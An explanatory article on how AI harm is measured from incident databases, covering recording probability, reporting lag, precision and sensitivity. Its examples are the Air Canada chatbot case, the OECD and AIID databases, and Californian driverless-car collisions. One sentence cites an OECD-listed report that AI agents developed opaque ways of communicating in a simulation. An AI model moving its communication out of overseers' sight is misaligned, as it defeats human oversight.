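# Measuring harmful AI behaviour in deployment: incident reports, confirmed failures and complaints

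## What a count of AI harm measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer customers' questions, drive cars, score loan applications and write software, and they sometimes harm people. Several organisations try to track this harm. The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue modelled on aviation's accident archives. Its founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that work on it began in late 2018. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news articles. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218. Courts, regulators and AI developers also keep records.

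People are quick to draw conclusions from incident databases. In 2026 the AI Incident Database said in a blog post that fraud with deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) had become "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran a headline about a "study" that had found such fraud on an industrial scale. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite this as a sign of how much the public wants such conclusions. They also argue that incident databases cannot measure risk by themselves, because risk depends on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents, and the databases hold neither figure.

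A count of incidents is an outcome measure, a rule that turns events in the world into a number. The number depends on the kind of record counted and on several things besides the amount of harm.

### Three kinds of record

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket, but Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 (Canadian) for two flights and could not get back the difference between the full and reduced fares.

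A complaint is a statement by a user or affected person to the company, a regulator or the public that a system did something wrong. Moffatt's emails to the airline are an example. On 8 February 2023 an Air Canada representative replied and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

Moffatt then went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body. On 14 February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. That made the event a confirmed failure, meaning that a body with access to the facts (a court, a regulator, the developer) has established it. The tribunal decided the case on the balance of probabilities, which it explains as "more likely than not".

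The same event also became an incident report, a record of an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, whether or not anyone has verified it. The title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 639* describes the chatbot as "reportedly" giving inaccurate information. The entry has six reports attached and dates the event to 11 November 2022. The OECD's *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024) is dated 15 February 2024, the day after the ruling. The OECD's reporting lag, the time between an event and its appearance in a record, was therefore about fifteen months, and a count of its entries by date would place this harm in 2024.

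If Air Canada had paid in February 2023, the only record of the event would probably be emails in the company's files. The tribunal's decision does not show how many other passengers received the same answer and gave up sooner, or never noticed the error.

### The four terms in a count

The number of entries in a record breaks down as follows:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × recording probability + false or out-of-scope entries

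Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The recording probability is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the record. A hypothetical chatbot, System A, holds 1 billion conversations in a year and harms users in 2 of every million, or 2,000 conversations in total. If the record contains 5% of those conversations and nothing else, the count is 100.

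Abraham et al. and Mengesha et al. both write that raw counts mix at least three things: exposure, how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, and how likely people are to notice and report it. The last term in the formula covers entries that do not belong in the count.

Suppose System A's count doubles the next year. Any of these histories would produce the same 200 entries:

| What changed | Conversations (million) | Harms per million | Recording probability | False or out-of-scope entries | Recorded count | Actual harms |
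|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first year) | 1,000 | 2 | 5% | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Exposure | 2,000 | 2 | 5% | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Harm rate | 1,000 | 4 | 5% | 0 | 200 | 4,000 |
| Recording probability | 1,000 | 2 | 10% | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| False entries | 1,000 | 2 | 5% | 100 | 200 | 2,000 |

A count of AI harms can double because of a higher harm rate, wider use, better recording or more false entries. Only a higher harm rate makes each conversation riskier. Wider use doubles the number of people harmed, which matters a great deal to a regulator, but the risk per conversation stays the same. Better recording and more false entries raise the count without changing the actual harm.

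In practice, the terms change quickly and at the same time. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and roughly 850 million in December 2025, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. If the other terms stayed constant, that growth would multiply a count by about six.

How likely an AI harm is to be recorded depends on public attention and on the effort put into detection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, describes two opposite effects on the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, but each incident gets less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests, only as a suspicion, that underreporting is much the larger effect. It also notes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a careful company can look worse than a careless one.

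Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) lists heightened awareness, new diagnostic tests and changed methods among the things that can make a disease appear to spread. Its 2001 guidelines for evaluating surveillance systems say that looking for such artifacts is often an initial step in investigating an outbreak. They also say that a system that misses many cases can still track a trend if the share it catches stays reasonably constant. That condition is hard for AI records to meet, because press interest and companies' own monitoring have changed so much within a few years.

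False and out-of-scope entries also arise in more ordinary ways, such as when a database lists one event twice or files an article about a general pattern as an event. Some entries concern a hazard, a circumstance that could lead to harm but has not yet done so, rather than realized harm, which a person or organisation has suffered. When Mengesha and colleagues looked at the OECD's monitor, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor labels them separately, but a reader who quotes the combined total of 14,530 as a count of harms is including the hazards, which make up more than a third of it.

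The formula also assumes that each harmful event produces one entry, which is often untrue. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) presents a catalogue of failures by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The catalogue gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it has. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor can file that as one incident or as one incident per family, and the definitions do not specify which.

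### How good a record is

Three ratios, all standard in epidemiology, describe the quality of a record. Sensitivity is the share of harmful events that a measure records. For System A it is 100 out of 2,000, or 5%, and for a complete record it equals the average recording probability. Precision, which the CDC calls "predictive value positive", is the share of recorded events that are harmful events of the kind being counted. Specificity is the share of harmless events that the measure leaves out.

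Specificity can mislead when harm is rare. Suppose one in every ten million of System A's harmless conversations also enters the record, because of a misread transcript or a mistaken news story. Specificity is then 99.99999%. But a billion conversations would produce about 100 false entries alongside 100 true ones, so precision is only 50%.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound on most forms of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. This holds as long as the database has fewer false entries than missed harms. The record for System A missed 1,900 harms, so it could contain many false entries and still give a lower bound. The argument could still fail for a rare harm that the press covers heavily.

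### From an event to an entry

An event has to get through several stages to become an entry, and its recording probability depends on all of them. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure and reporting, capture by the database, and fit with the database's scope.

Detection means that the harm occurs and somebody could notice it. Moffatt noticed because the airline refused to refund a definite sum. Paeth and colleagues describe a case at the other extreme, in which YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election. A single viewer could not notice this effect, because it appears only across many viewers, and it is not obvious that any one of them was harmed.

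At the attribution stage, someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. This requires judging what would have happened had the system behaved differently, which Paeth and colleagues accept is sometimes impossible to know. Attribution is uncertain even in the Air Canada case. The tribunal confirmed that a chatbot misled a customer, but its decision never mentions artificial intelligence. The tribunal described chatbots in general as automated systems and remarked that the airline had given no information about the nature of its chatbot. As far as the decision shows, the chatbot could have run on fixed scripts, yet the OECD entry calls it "AI-powered" and refers to the AI system's malfunction.

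Recording means that somebody creates a record of the harm that survives. Moffatt had kept a screenshot. In other cases, as Paeth and colleagues note, a system's logs may lack the relevant details or someone may destroy them, and then a duty to report cannot recover the missing information.

Whether an AI failure is disclosed depends on what the holder of the record could lose by disclosing it. McGregor argues that companies are in the best position to understand AI failures but also have the strongest reason not to write them down, since a plaintiff's lawyers may later obtain the document. Many companies instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purpose without using the word "harm". In *The Agent Incident Registry*, one independent research site supplies the largest block of sources, and vendors with mature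 disclosure programmes are more visible. The paper therefore does not present its counts as estimates of how often failures happen or how risky a vendor is.

Volunteers who submit articles, or software that sorts the news, still have to pick up the report for a database, and the event has to fit that database's definitions. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, so it can include a self-driving car that ran a red light and hit nobody, which a register of injuries would leave out.

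The scope of a count can change the mix of incidents as well as their number. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of 9,001 incidents, it excludes 6,771 because no AI company or other actor implicated in them files with the commission, and another 329 because the filings did not exist at the right times, leaving 1,901. Malicious use made up 43% of the full set but only 8% of the remainder, largely because many such incidents have no named AI actor to match, while AI system safety rose from 13% to 30%. The restriction suits a paper about corporate disclosure, but a reader who took the 1,901 incidents as representative of AI harm in general would conclude that malicious use is a minor problem.

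Losses at successive stages multiply. If each of System A's harms that reaches a stage has a 61% chance of passing it, 5% pass all six stages. If the chance is 52%, 2% do, so a modest disadvantage at every stage cuts the final figure by more than half.

### Which harms get through

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms that are easily recorded are acute, dramatic, novel and clearly connected with AI, and they affect English speakers who have the means to publicise them. Two examples are an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and a fatal self-driving car collision that a regulator investigates. Algorithmic discrimination is moderately likely to be recorded if somebody sues. Mengesha and colleagues place among the least likely a case in which a credit-scoring model penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No claimant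 can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional disturbance rarely produce a distinct event that anyone could report. Every incident in the collection comes through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people halt harmful AI systems, expects its database to capture deepfakes and misinformation more readily than less noticeable failures, and says the share of all incidents it contains is unknown.

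These judgments are about what is missing from the record, so they are hard to check using the record itself. One exception is the Dutch benefits scandal, which is in the AI Incident Database even though it was slow, bureaucratic and not in English. But it was large enough to bring down a government, and few slow harms are that large.

### Two systems, one misleading comparison

The usual way to compare counts fairly is to divide each by exposure. CDC's *Lesson 1*, from an introductory epidemiology course, illustrates this with births. In 2003 Pennsylvania had 140,660 births and Delaware had 11,264, but Delaware had the higher rate, at 13.8 per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, compared with 11.4 in Pennsylvania. Division gives the right answer here because both states register practically every birth, but we can't assume that AI records are as complete.

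A second invented chatbot, System B, has a tenth of System A's conversations and twice its harm rate. A smaller share of its harms is recorded, perhaps because its users discuss private matters with it that they would not tell a reporter.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations (million) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harms per million conversations | 2 | 4 |
| Actual harms | 2,000 | 400 |
| Recording probability | 5% | 2% |
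| Recorded count | 100 | 8 |
| Recorded count per million conversations | 0.10 | 0.08 |

A has more than twelve times as many records as B. Dividing by the number of conversations correctly removes most of that gap, but A still looks worse, with 0.10 records per million conversations to B's 0.08, even though a conversation with B is twice as likely to do harm.

Dividing a count by exposure gives the harm rate multiplied by the recording probability, so differences in recording still affect the result. B's harm rate is twice A's, so B will look worse only if its recording probability is more than half of A's, or above 2.5%. At 2%, B looks slightly safer than A, and a reader could not detect the error from the count or the usage figures. A fair comparison therefore requires both dividing by exposure and accounting for the recording probabilities, either with the statistical methods described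 in a later section or by using a record that misses very little.

### The price of proof

Counting only proven cases reduces the number of false entries. It also usually makes the count less sensitive, because it excludes real cases that nobody managed to prove.

The CDC course illustrates the trade-off with case definitions, the rules for deciding who counts as ill. Its rule for a suspected case of rubella is "any generalized rash illness of acute onset", which catches nearly all rubella but also measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. Investigators looking for the source of a Salmonella outbreak count only patients with a laboratory result, so they undercount the sick. The better rule depends on whether the purpose is to find every possible case, as when officials watch for plague, or to avoid including wrong ones, as when investigators trace a cause.

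Suppose, using invented figures, that System A causes 2,000 harms and users send the company 1,000 complaints, 400 of which describe real harms. The complaints capture 20% of the harms (their sensitivity), and 40% of the complaints are correct (their precision). If courts and regulators confirm 10 failures, all real, those confirmations have a precision of 100% but a sensitivity of only 0.5%. Complaints are therefore a better guide to the total amount of harm, provided someone can estimate the share that are false, while confirmed failures are better evidence against the company in any single case.

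Raising sensitivity tends to lower precision, but not always. The CDC guidelines say that precision "might decrease" as sensitivity rises, and that good communication between those who report cases and the agency that receives them can improve it. A record can also keep weak entries and label how certain each one is, as doctors do with suspected, probable and confirmed measles. One of the classification schemes that Paeth and colleagues describe does something similar for the causes of AI incidents, marking each as known or potential so that readers can decide later how much certainty to require.

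A high standard of proof does not make a record representative either. Moffatt had a screenshot, a receipt and access to a cheap tribunal, and pursued a claim of $880 for more than a year without a lawyer. Most people with a loss of that size would presumably not have pursued it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the more general point that the number of lawsuits depends on how the legal market responds to AI as well as on the underlying harm. The probability that a failure is recorded as confirmed therefore varies with the size of the loss, the quality of the evidence and the claimant's patience.

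## Incident databases built from news reports

Most AI incidents enter the public record because a journalist wrote about them. Four projects turn such articles into data: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a repository called AIAAIC, and a tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They differ in who or what reads the articles and in what they count as an incident.

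### How the databases find and sort events

Anyone can send an article to the AIID through a web form, and editors review it before publication. They accept an alleged harm or near harm if it implicates an AI system, and they do not define harm strictly. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a contributor needs only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. Most contributors have submitted one article, but a handful have submitted hundreds, so the contents depend heavily on what a few people choose to look for. The most active contributors are current or former editors. To avoid counting an event twice, the editors group all the articles about it under one numbered incident, which may have a single article or as many as 58.

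The OECD's monitor relies on software at nearly every step. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) describes how it worked in 2024. Event Registry, a commercial service, collected news from around the world, grouped articles into incidents and classified the harms automatically. Each entry took its headline and summary from the article from the most visited website.

The OECD's monitor also publishes an explanation, labelled "AI generated", of why an event counts as an incident or a hazard. The other possible labels are "complementary information", "beneficial use" and "unrelated". When a government temporarily banned AI glasses over privacy fears, the monitor classed the event as a hazard because nobody had yet reported a harm. It classed another event as an incident because somebody claimed that people had already lost their jobs to an AI system, although its explanation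 describes the claim as anonymous and unverified. The monitor's incidents therefore include harms that somebody has reported but nobody has verified.

The OECD sets a low bar for what counts as a hazard. Its entries include a warning by China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats and a report that AI agents developed opaque ways of communicating in a simulation. In September 2026 it listed a total of about 17,600 incidents and hazards.

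The AIID classes the self-driving car that ran a red light and hit nobody as an incident, whereas the monitor's reasoning about the glasses would make it a hazard. The AIID has a separate category, "issues", for harms that have yet to occur or that nobody has detected. Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the AIID's editors, say these are often "incidents waiting to happen" and plan to align the category with the OECD's hazards.

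Richards and colleagues describe AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) as similar to the AIID. Members of the public submit reports, mostly from news and trade media, and editors review them. Its name suggests a wider scope that includes controversies without injuries and algorithms that are not AI. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, AIAAIC gives only the year of an event, while the OECD gives the full date, so AIAAIC can't be used to track monthly trends.

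The MIT tracker uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and sort them by risk, cause and severity. The AIID introduced the tool as a proof of concept, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that it covers 1,600 incidents. Because the tracker uses the AIID's entries and does not look for incidents itself, its totals cannot independently confirm the AIID's.

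The tracker's labels need checking too. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot in which two expert reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The reviewers often disagreed about severity, with an agreement score of 0.31 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. When the models assigned incidents to the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act, four of the eight agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, one model matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five classification schemes, but the team tested it on the same ten incidents it had used to improve the instructions. The Initiative plans a larger study with incidents held back for testing. The World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have already used the tracker's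 output to describe trends.

### One event or thousands

The AIID's editors have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. In July 2026 the chat platform Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake because its automated moderation misjudged harmless images. *AI Incident Roundup*, by the editor Atherton (2026), lists this as one incident. It also lists as one incident the failure of Google's earthquake alerts to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the 2023 disaster in Turkey. But it has separate entries for two crashes in Chicago, two days apart, in which delivery robots from different companies hit bus shelters.

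Each decision is reasonable, since the robots failed separately and the Discord bans had a common cause. But a reader who adds up the entries counts a broken bus shelter the same as 8,000 wrongful bans. The problem is worse for systems with many users. Paeth and colleagues point out that a popular chatbot with even a small probability of inventing facts can affect thousands of people, and that a translation system can repeat an offensive error for one user after another.

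The editors propose recording a repeated incident as a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as one already in the database. In principle, this lets them record each repetition quickly without creating a new incident for every victim. But they need to know the cause, which press reports often leave out. Paeth and colleagues give the example of car crashes. Sudden braking on a highway may cause one crash and a misread stop sign another, but articles about several crashes often lack the technical details to tell them apart. One AIID entry covers a US investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

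Long campaigns are also hard to count as incidents. A disinformation operation may publish hundreds of fakes over several years, and journalists may describe it as one continuing story. The AIID has an entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, and other entries for whole Russian campaigns.

When it is uncertain whether AI caused an event, it is also uncertain whether the event belongs in the database. The editors deal with this mainly by hedging, and most titles include "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". In the title for a fatal crash in Texas, they attribute the link with driver assistance to the driver's own account. For many deepfakes, nobody has even shown that AI made the video. These hedges are lost when the entries are counted, so a suspected case adds as much to the total as a confirmed one.

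### Why one year has two totals

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, publishes the best-known annual series of incident counts. It uses the AIID and reportedly gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Cybernews, a commercial publisher, analysed the same database in January 2026 and found 346 incidents for 2025, according to the technology magazine Voice&Data.

Both figures can be right because the AIID records when each event happened, but its editors often add events months or years later, so the total for a past year keeps rising. Atherton explains that much of the work between February and April 2026 went into finding incidents that the database had missed, especially in languages other than English. The additions included a fake advertisement from 2023 that used the footballer Luka Modrić, and those in the next quarter included a wrongful arrest from June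 2021.

According to the dates in Atherton's two lists, at least 44 of the 257 incidents added between February and July 2026 took place in 2025, and at least a dozen in 2024. If Cybernews counted by the date of the event, repeating its count at the end of July would have given at least 390 incidents for 2025, unless the editors had removed or merged some in the meantime. A total of 362 is about what one would expect from a count made between those two.

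The delay also affects comparisons between years. If Stanford's researchers counted 2024's incidents early in 2025 and 2025's early in 2026, there was about the same time to add incidents for each year, so the 55% rise is at least based on comparable counts. Counting both years on the same day would be less fair, because the earlier year would have had twelve more months of additions.

An alternative is to count by the date on which an incident received its number. That total never changes afterwards, but it measures the editors' output. The roundups, including those for August to October 2025 and November 2025 to January 2026, give these figures:

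| Period | Incident numbers | New incidents |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 1153–1253 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 |

Incident numbers have since passed 1780, according to an entry on AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*. Atherton warns against reading the jump to 148 as an acceleration. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election had prompted him to search the local press and then work backwards in time. At least 15 of the quarter's new incidents concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in his category for political influence operations. If the batch were a representative sample, more than half of the world's political manipulation with AI would be happening in Kosovo. Kosovo's share is high because Atherton searched there, and it may have had no more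 such incidents per person than its neighbours.

Alongside its counts, the OECD reports incidents as a percentage of all AI events in the news, and it notes that this percentage has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. Dividing by the volume of AI news removes some of the effect of growing press interest, but it does not measure the risk of using AI, because the percentage would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

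### Six hundred labour incidents, or fifty-seven

Ledford asked how well two databases would inform a policymaker about AI's harms to workers. On 1 August 2024 he searched the OECD's monitor for events in the United States since January 2023 that affected workers. The search returned 600 incidents, drawn from 6,744 news reports. On the same day he downloaded the whole AIID, which then held 721 incidents, and narrowed it to 57 that concerned labour.

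The two figures come from very different procedures. The monitor's software applied the label "workers" to its 600 incidents. It marked 35% of them, around 210, as future threats that had not yet harmed anyone. The label covered people who build AI systems as well as those whose jobs the systems changed.

The AIID had no such label, so Ledford searched its articles for seven terms, among them "hiring", "firing" and "worker death", and read the results. He kept an incident only if an article showed that AI had already contributed to a harm or risk at work. He also left out most deepfakes and decisions about unemployment benefits.

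The monitor's figure covers one country, nineteen months and both present and future harm, while the AIID's covers every country and year in the database but uses a much narrower definition. Removing the future threats would reduce the monitor's 600 to about 390, which still leaves a large gap. Nobody checked the 600 by hand, so the study cannot show how much of that gap comes from the monitor's wider reading of the news and how much from loose labels.

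The number of incidents found by searching the AIID can depend heavily on a single word. "Scheduling" matched only six of the 57 labour incidents, and nothing else. "Compensation" matched 33 incidents, but only 11 concerned labour, since the word also appears in stories about payouts to consumers. In the terms of the previous section, "compensation" had higher sensitivity than "scheduling" but lower precision.

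Press coverage influenced which workers appeared to be at risk in the monitor. Incidents affecting workers clustered in arts and entertainment, and 70% of those were future threats. Hollywood's strikes over AI received heavy coverage during the period. Ledford warns that the news may overrepresent such sectors, regardless of how exposed their workers actually are. An official who used the monitor to set priorities could therefore overlook risks to workers who get less coverage, such as warehouse staff.

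### Comparing products by their counts

Cybernews also counted the products named in the entries. ChatGPT appears in 35 incidents from 2025, and xAI's Grok, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini appear in 11 each. These counts are not enough to conclude that ChatGPT is about three times as dangerous as the other chatbots, or that the other three are equally safe.

The incident counts don't account for how many people use each product. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users at the end of 2025 and was named in 3.2 times as many incidents as each of its three rivals. A rival with fewer than about 270 million weekly users would therefore have more named incidents per user than ChatGPT. The three rivals have 11 incidents each, but if one had ten times as many users as another, it would have a tenth as many incidents per user.

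Weekly users are a crude measure of exposure. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night, and software developers may run Claude inside other products whose users don't know they are using it.

Unnamed systems are a larger problem. The counts for the four products add up to 68, so at least 278 of the 346 incidents name none of them. Most of the year's incidents name no system at all. Deepfakes account for 179 of the total, and a fraud victim rarely learns which program cloned a relative's voice. If 25 of the 278 had involved Gemini, its count would pass ChatGPT's. Journalists may also be more likely to name ChatGPT than a less familiar product, which would raise the probability that its incidents are recorded under its name.

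A product can also be named in an incident without being at fault. ChatGPT's 35 incidents range from copyright disputes in German courts to concerns about users' mental health. One incident that the AIID added in 2026 concerns Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, so Claude was the target. Another concerns Google's allegation that criminals used Gemini to build phishing sites. The developer publicised the abuse in both cases, and a company that does this often will raise its own product's incident count.

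With numbers this small, chance matters too. An expected count anywhere from about 5 to 20 could produce 11 incidents in a given year, so the three-way tie could hide a real difference even within the record. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 35 and 11, which shows that ChatGPT featured in more of the harms that reached the AIID. That is useful for deciding which company's incidents to read first, but ranking the products by safety would also require usage figures, an estimate of how often each product's harms get recorded, and a rule for which kinds of incident count against the product.

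Driverless cars allow a better test of the AIID because the law requires crash reports for them, while chatbots have no equivalent reports. A later section compares the AIID with these crash reports.

### What the entries do support

The databases are more useful for learning what happened in the cases they contain. Richards and colleagues used the AIID to study how developers and others react after an incident. In March 2025 they downloaded 962 incidents, with 4,743 reports, and sorted them by who had built the system, who had deployed it and whom it had harmed. They then examined the 48 incidents that the AIID's editors had tagged as having a response, meaning a public acknowledgement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible.

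Richards and colleagues found no link between accountability and whether the culprit was known. Many cases in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew little or no formal response. Deepfake cases, where the maker was usually unknown, produced the strongest demands for new laws. The study also found tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post.

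Only 5% of the incidents had a response tag, but companies may have responded to others. The editors began tagging in 2023, and they can tag only a response that somebody has submitted, so a private apology or refund would not be recorded. The study compares similar incidents with each other, so it does not need a complete count of harms. This does not fully remove the effect of publicity, because an event that attracts many journalists is probably more likely both to enter the database and to get an answer from the company.

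*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from three of the databases: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. The findings are therefore mostly about events that the OECD's software selected, although two of the researchers then read and classified each one.

Sexualised depictions and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total. The study also assigned each incident one main failure. In 779 cases this was a failure in how people had deployed or governed the system, such as putting it in a setting where it broke ordinary expectations about children's safety. In 196 it was a technical failure of the model. The study argues from this contrast that testing models before release will miss much of the harm to children.

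The classification of sexual cases is more reliable than the split between deployment and technical failures. *Safe by Benchmark* measured how well two readers agreed on a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing their answers. Agreement scored 0.73 on the type of harm and 0.67 on the failure, where 1 is perfect and researchers conventionally want more than 0.80 for firm conclusions. The paper therefore treats its findings about failures as provisional. The readers disagreed most over questions such as whether someone had used a system improperly or maliciously, which is often a matter of interpretation.

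The study also explains how a slow harm can go unnoticed until it becomes acute. It describes a fourteen-year-old who formed a relationship with a companion chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. No single message in such a relationship has to break a safety rule. The researchers classified the harm as loss of life because that was the reported outcome. A child who became withdrawn after the same months of conversation, but did not die, would probably not appear in any of the three databases.

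News-based databases do include some harms that develop slowly. Addiction or compulsive use was the largest group of psychological harms, with 79 incidents. A lawsuit or official complaint may have given journalists an event to report, but the study did not record how each case came to light. Some codes in its scheme matched no incidents, including children's desensitisation to disturbing material. Desensitisation may be rare, but a single child's case also seems unlikely to make the news.

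### Learning from cases

The stated aim of the AI Incident Database is to learn from experience in order to prevent bad outcomes, and its editors do not claim to measure how often harm occurs. One well-described failure is useful for that aim even if nobody knows how many others there were. For example, a hospital about to buy an AI system needs to know how similar systems have gone wrong. In August 2026 Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton argued on the database's blog that incident data becomes more valuable when people use it to prevent a recurrence.

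This is a good defence against the charge that the database is incomplete. It also explains some editorial choices that would be odd in a statistical survey, such as searching one country's press in depth. Atherton hoped to preserve incidents from Kosovo that international news had overlooked. Those entries are valuable to somebody trying to learn how election fakes work, regardless of how they affect the totals.

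It is less certain whether developers learn from the entries. Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that news reports rarely contain enough technical detail for an engineer to avoid repeating a mistake. As an example of a case with enough detail, they cite the first death of a pedestrian in a crash with an autonomous vehicle. A 2022 study of that crash identified 24 sources of risk, ranging from technology to organisational culture, but it could draw on reports by official investigators, which most incidents lack. The AIID has tried to fill the gap by inviting companies to respond and by planning for outside experts to suggest likely causes. When Richards and colleagues wrote, 5.8% of new incidents had a response and none had an expert's suggestion.

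The editors sometimes write in ways that encourage the statistical reading they warn against. In May 2026 Atherton described "an uptick" in failures by AI agents, which a later section covers. His roundup put 7 of 109 incidents in the category for agents and workflow software and 5 in the cybersecurity category. The next roundup merged the two categories and put 11 of 148 incidents there, which looks like a slight fall from the earlier total of 12. But several notable agent incidents from late July had missed the cutoff and would appear in the following roundup. Neither the rise nor the fall is much evidence of how often agents fail, and a company trying to prevent such failures would learn more from reading the entries.

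## Driverless cars: news reports, mandatory crash reports and insurance claims

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report the cars' mileage and collisions to the state, including collisions that no journalist hears of. Researchers can therefore check the AIID against a fuller record. A federal order extends crash reporting to the rest of the country, and insurance claims provide a third record of the same cars.

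### The AIID against California's collision reports

Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of collisions reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) with the monthly number of self-driving incidents in the AIID. Companies must report a collision to the DMV within ten days or face penalties. The database had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, drawn from 565 news reports. The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025.

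The AIID had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and California had between 0 and 22 collisions. (The paper also says that California had at least one collision every month, so the 0 may be an error.) Months with many collisions had hardly more AIID incidents than other months. The correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. News reports can lag behind a crash, so the researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation, at a delay of two months, was 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

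They then tested whether the two series would lead to the same judgement about risk. Their method, which borrows from epidemiology, assigns each month to one of six phases according to how many events there were and whether the number was rising. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two series landed in the same phase in 15.3% of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7%, given how often each phase appeared in each series. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

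kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.056 / 0.903 = 0.062

That is close to 0, the value expected by chance, so inferring the phase from the AIID alone would have been little better than guessing.

In the last test, an algorithm looked for turning points, the dates when the typical monthly number shifts. It found five in California's reports and three in the AIID, but only two matched, in February 2021 and November 2024. California's other three were in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. The paper links them to changes in testing during the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, then one of the two largest operators in the state.

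The Cruise suspension shows that a news-based count may not fall when collisions do. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet, and the company stopped operating. The DMV's record shows six to eight Cruise collisions a month before the suspension and almost none after it. In the AIID, the average number of self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which the paper attributes to a surge in media coverage, though the rise was too small to rule out chance.

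### How much of the disagreement is built in

The method accounts for part of the low agreement. The AIID had no incident in 46 of the 85 months that Abraham and colleagues compared, and they classed all 46 as "no evidenced occurrence". California had no months in that phase, so the two series could agree in only 39 months. They agreed in 13 of those, or a third. If California's phases were as common in those 39 months as they were overall, the series would agree by chance in about 21% of them, and kappa for those months would be roughly 0.15. That is higher than the 0.062 for all 85 months, but still weak.

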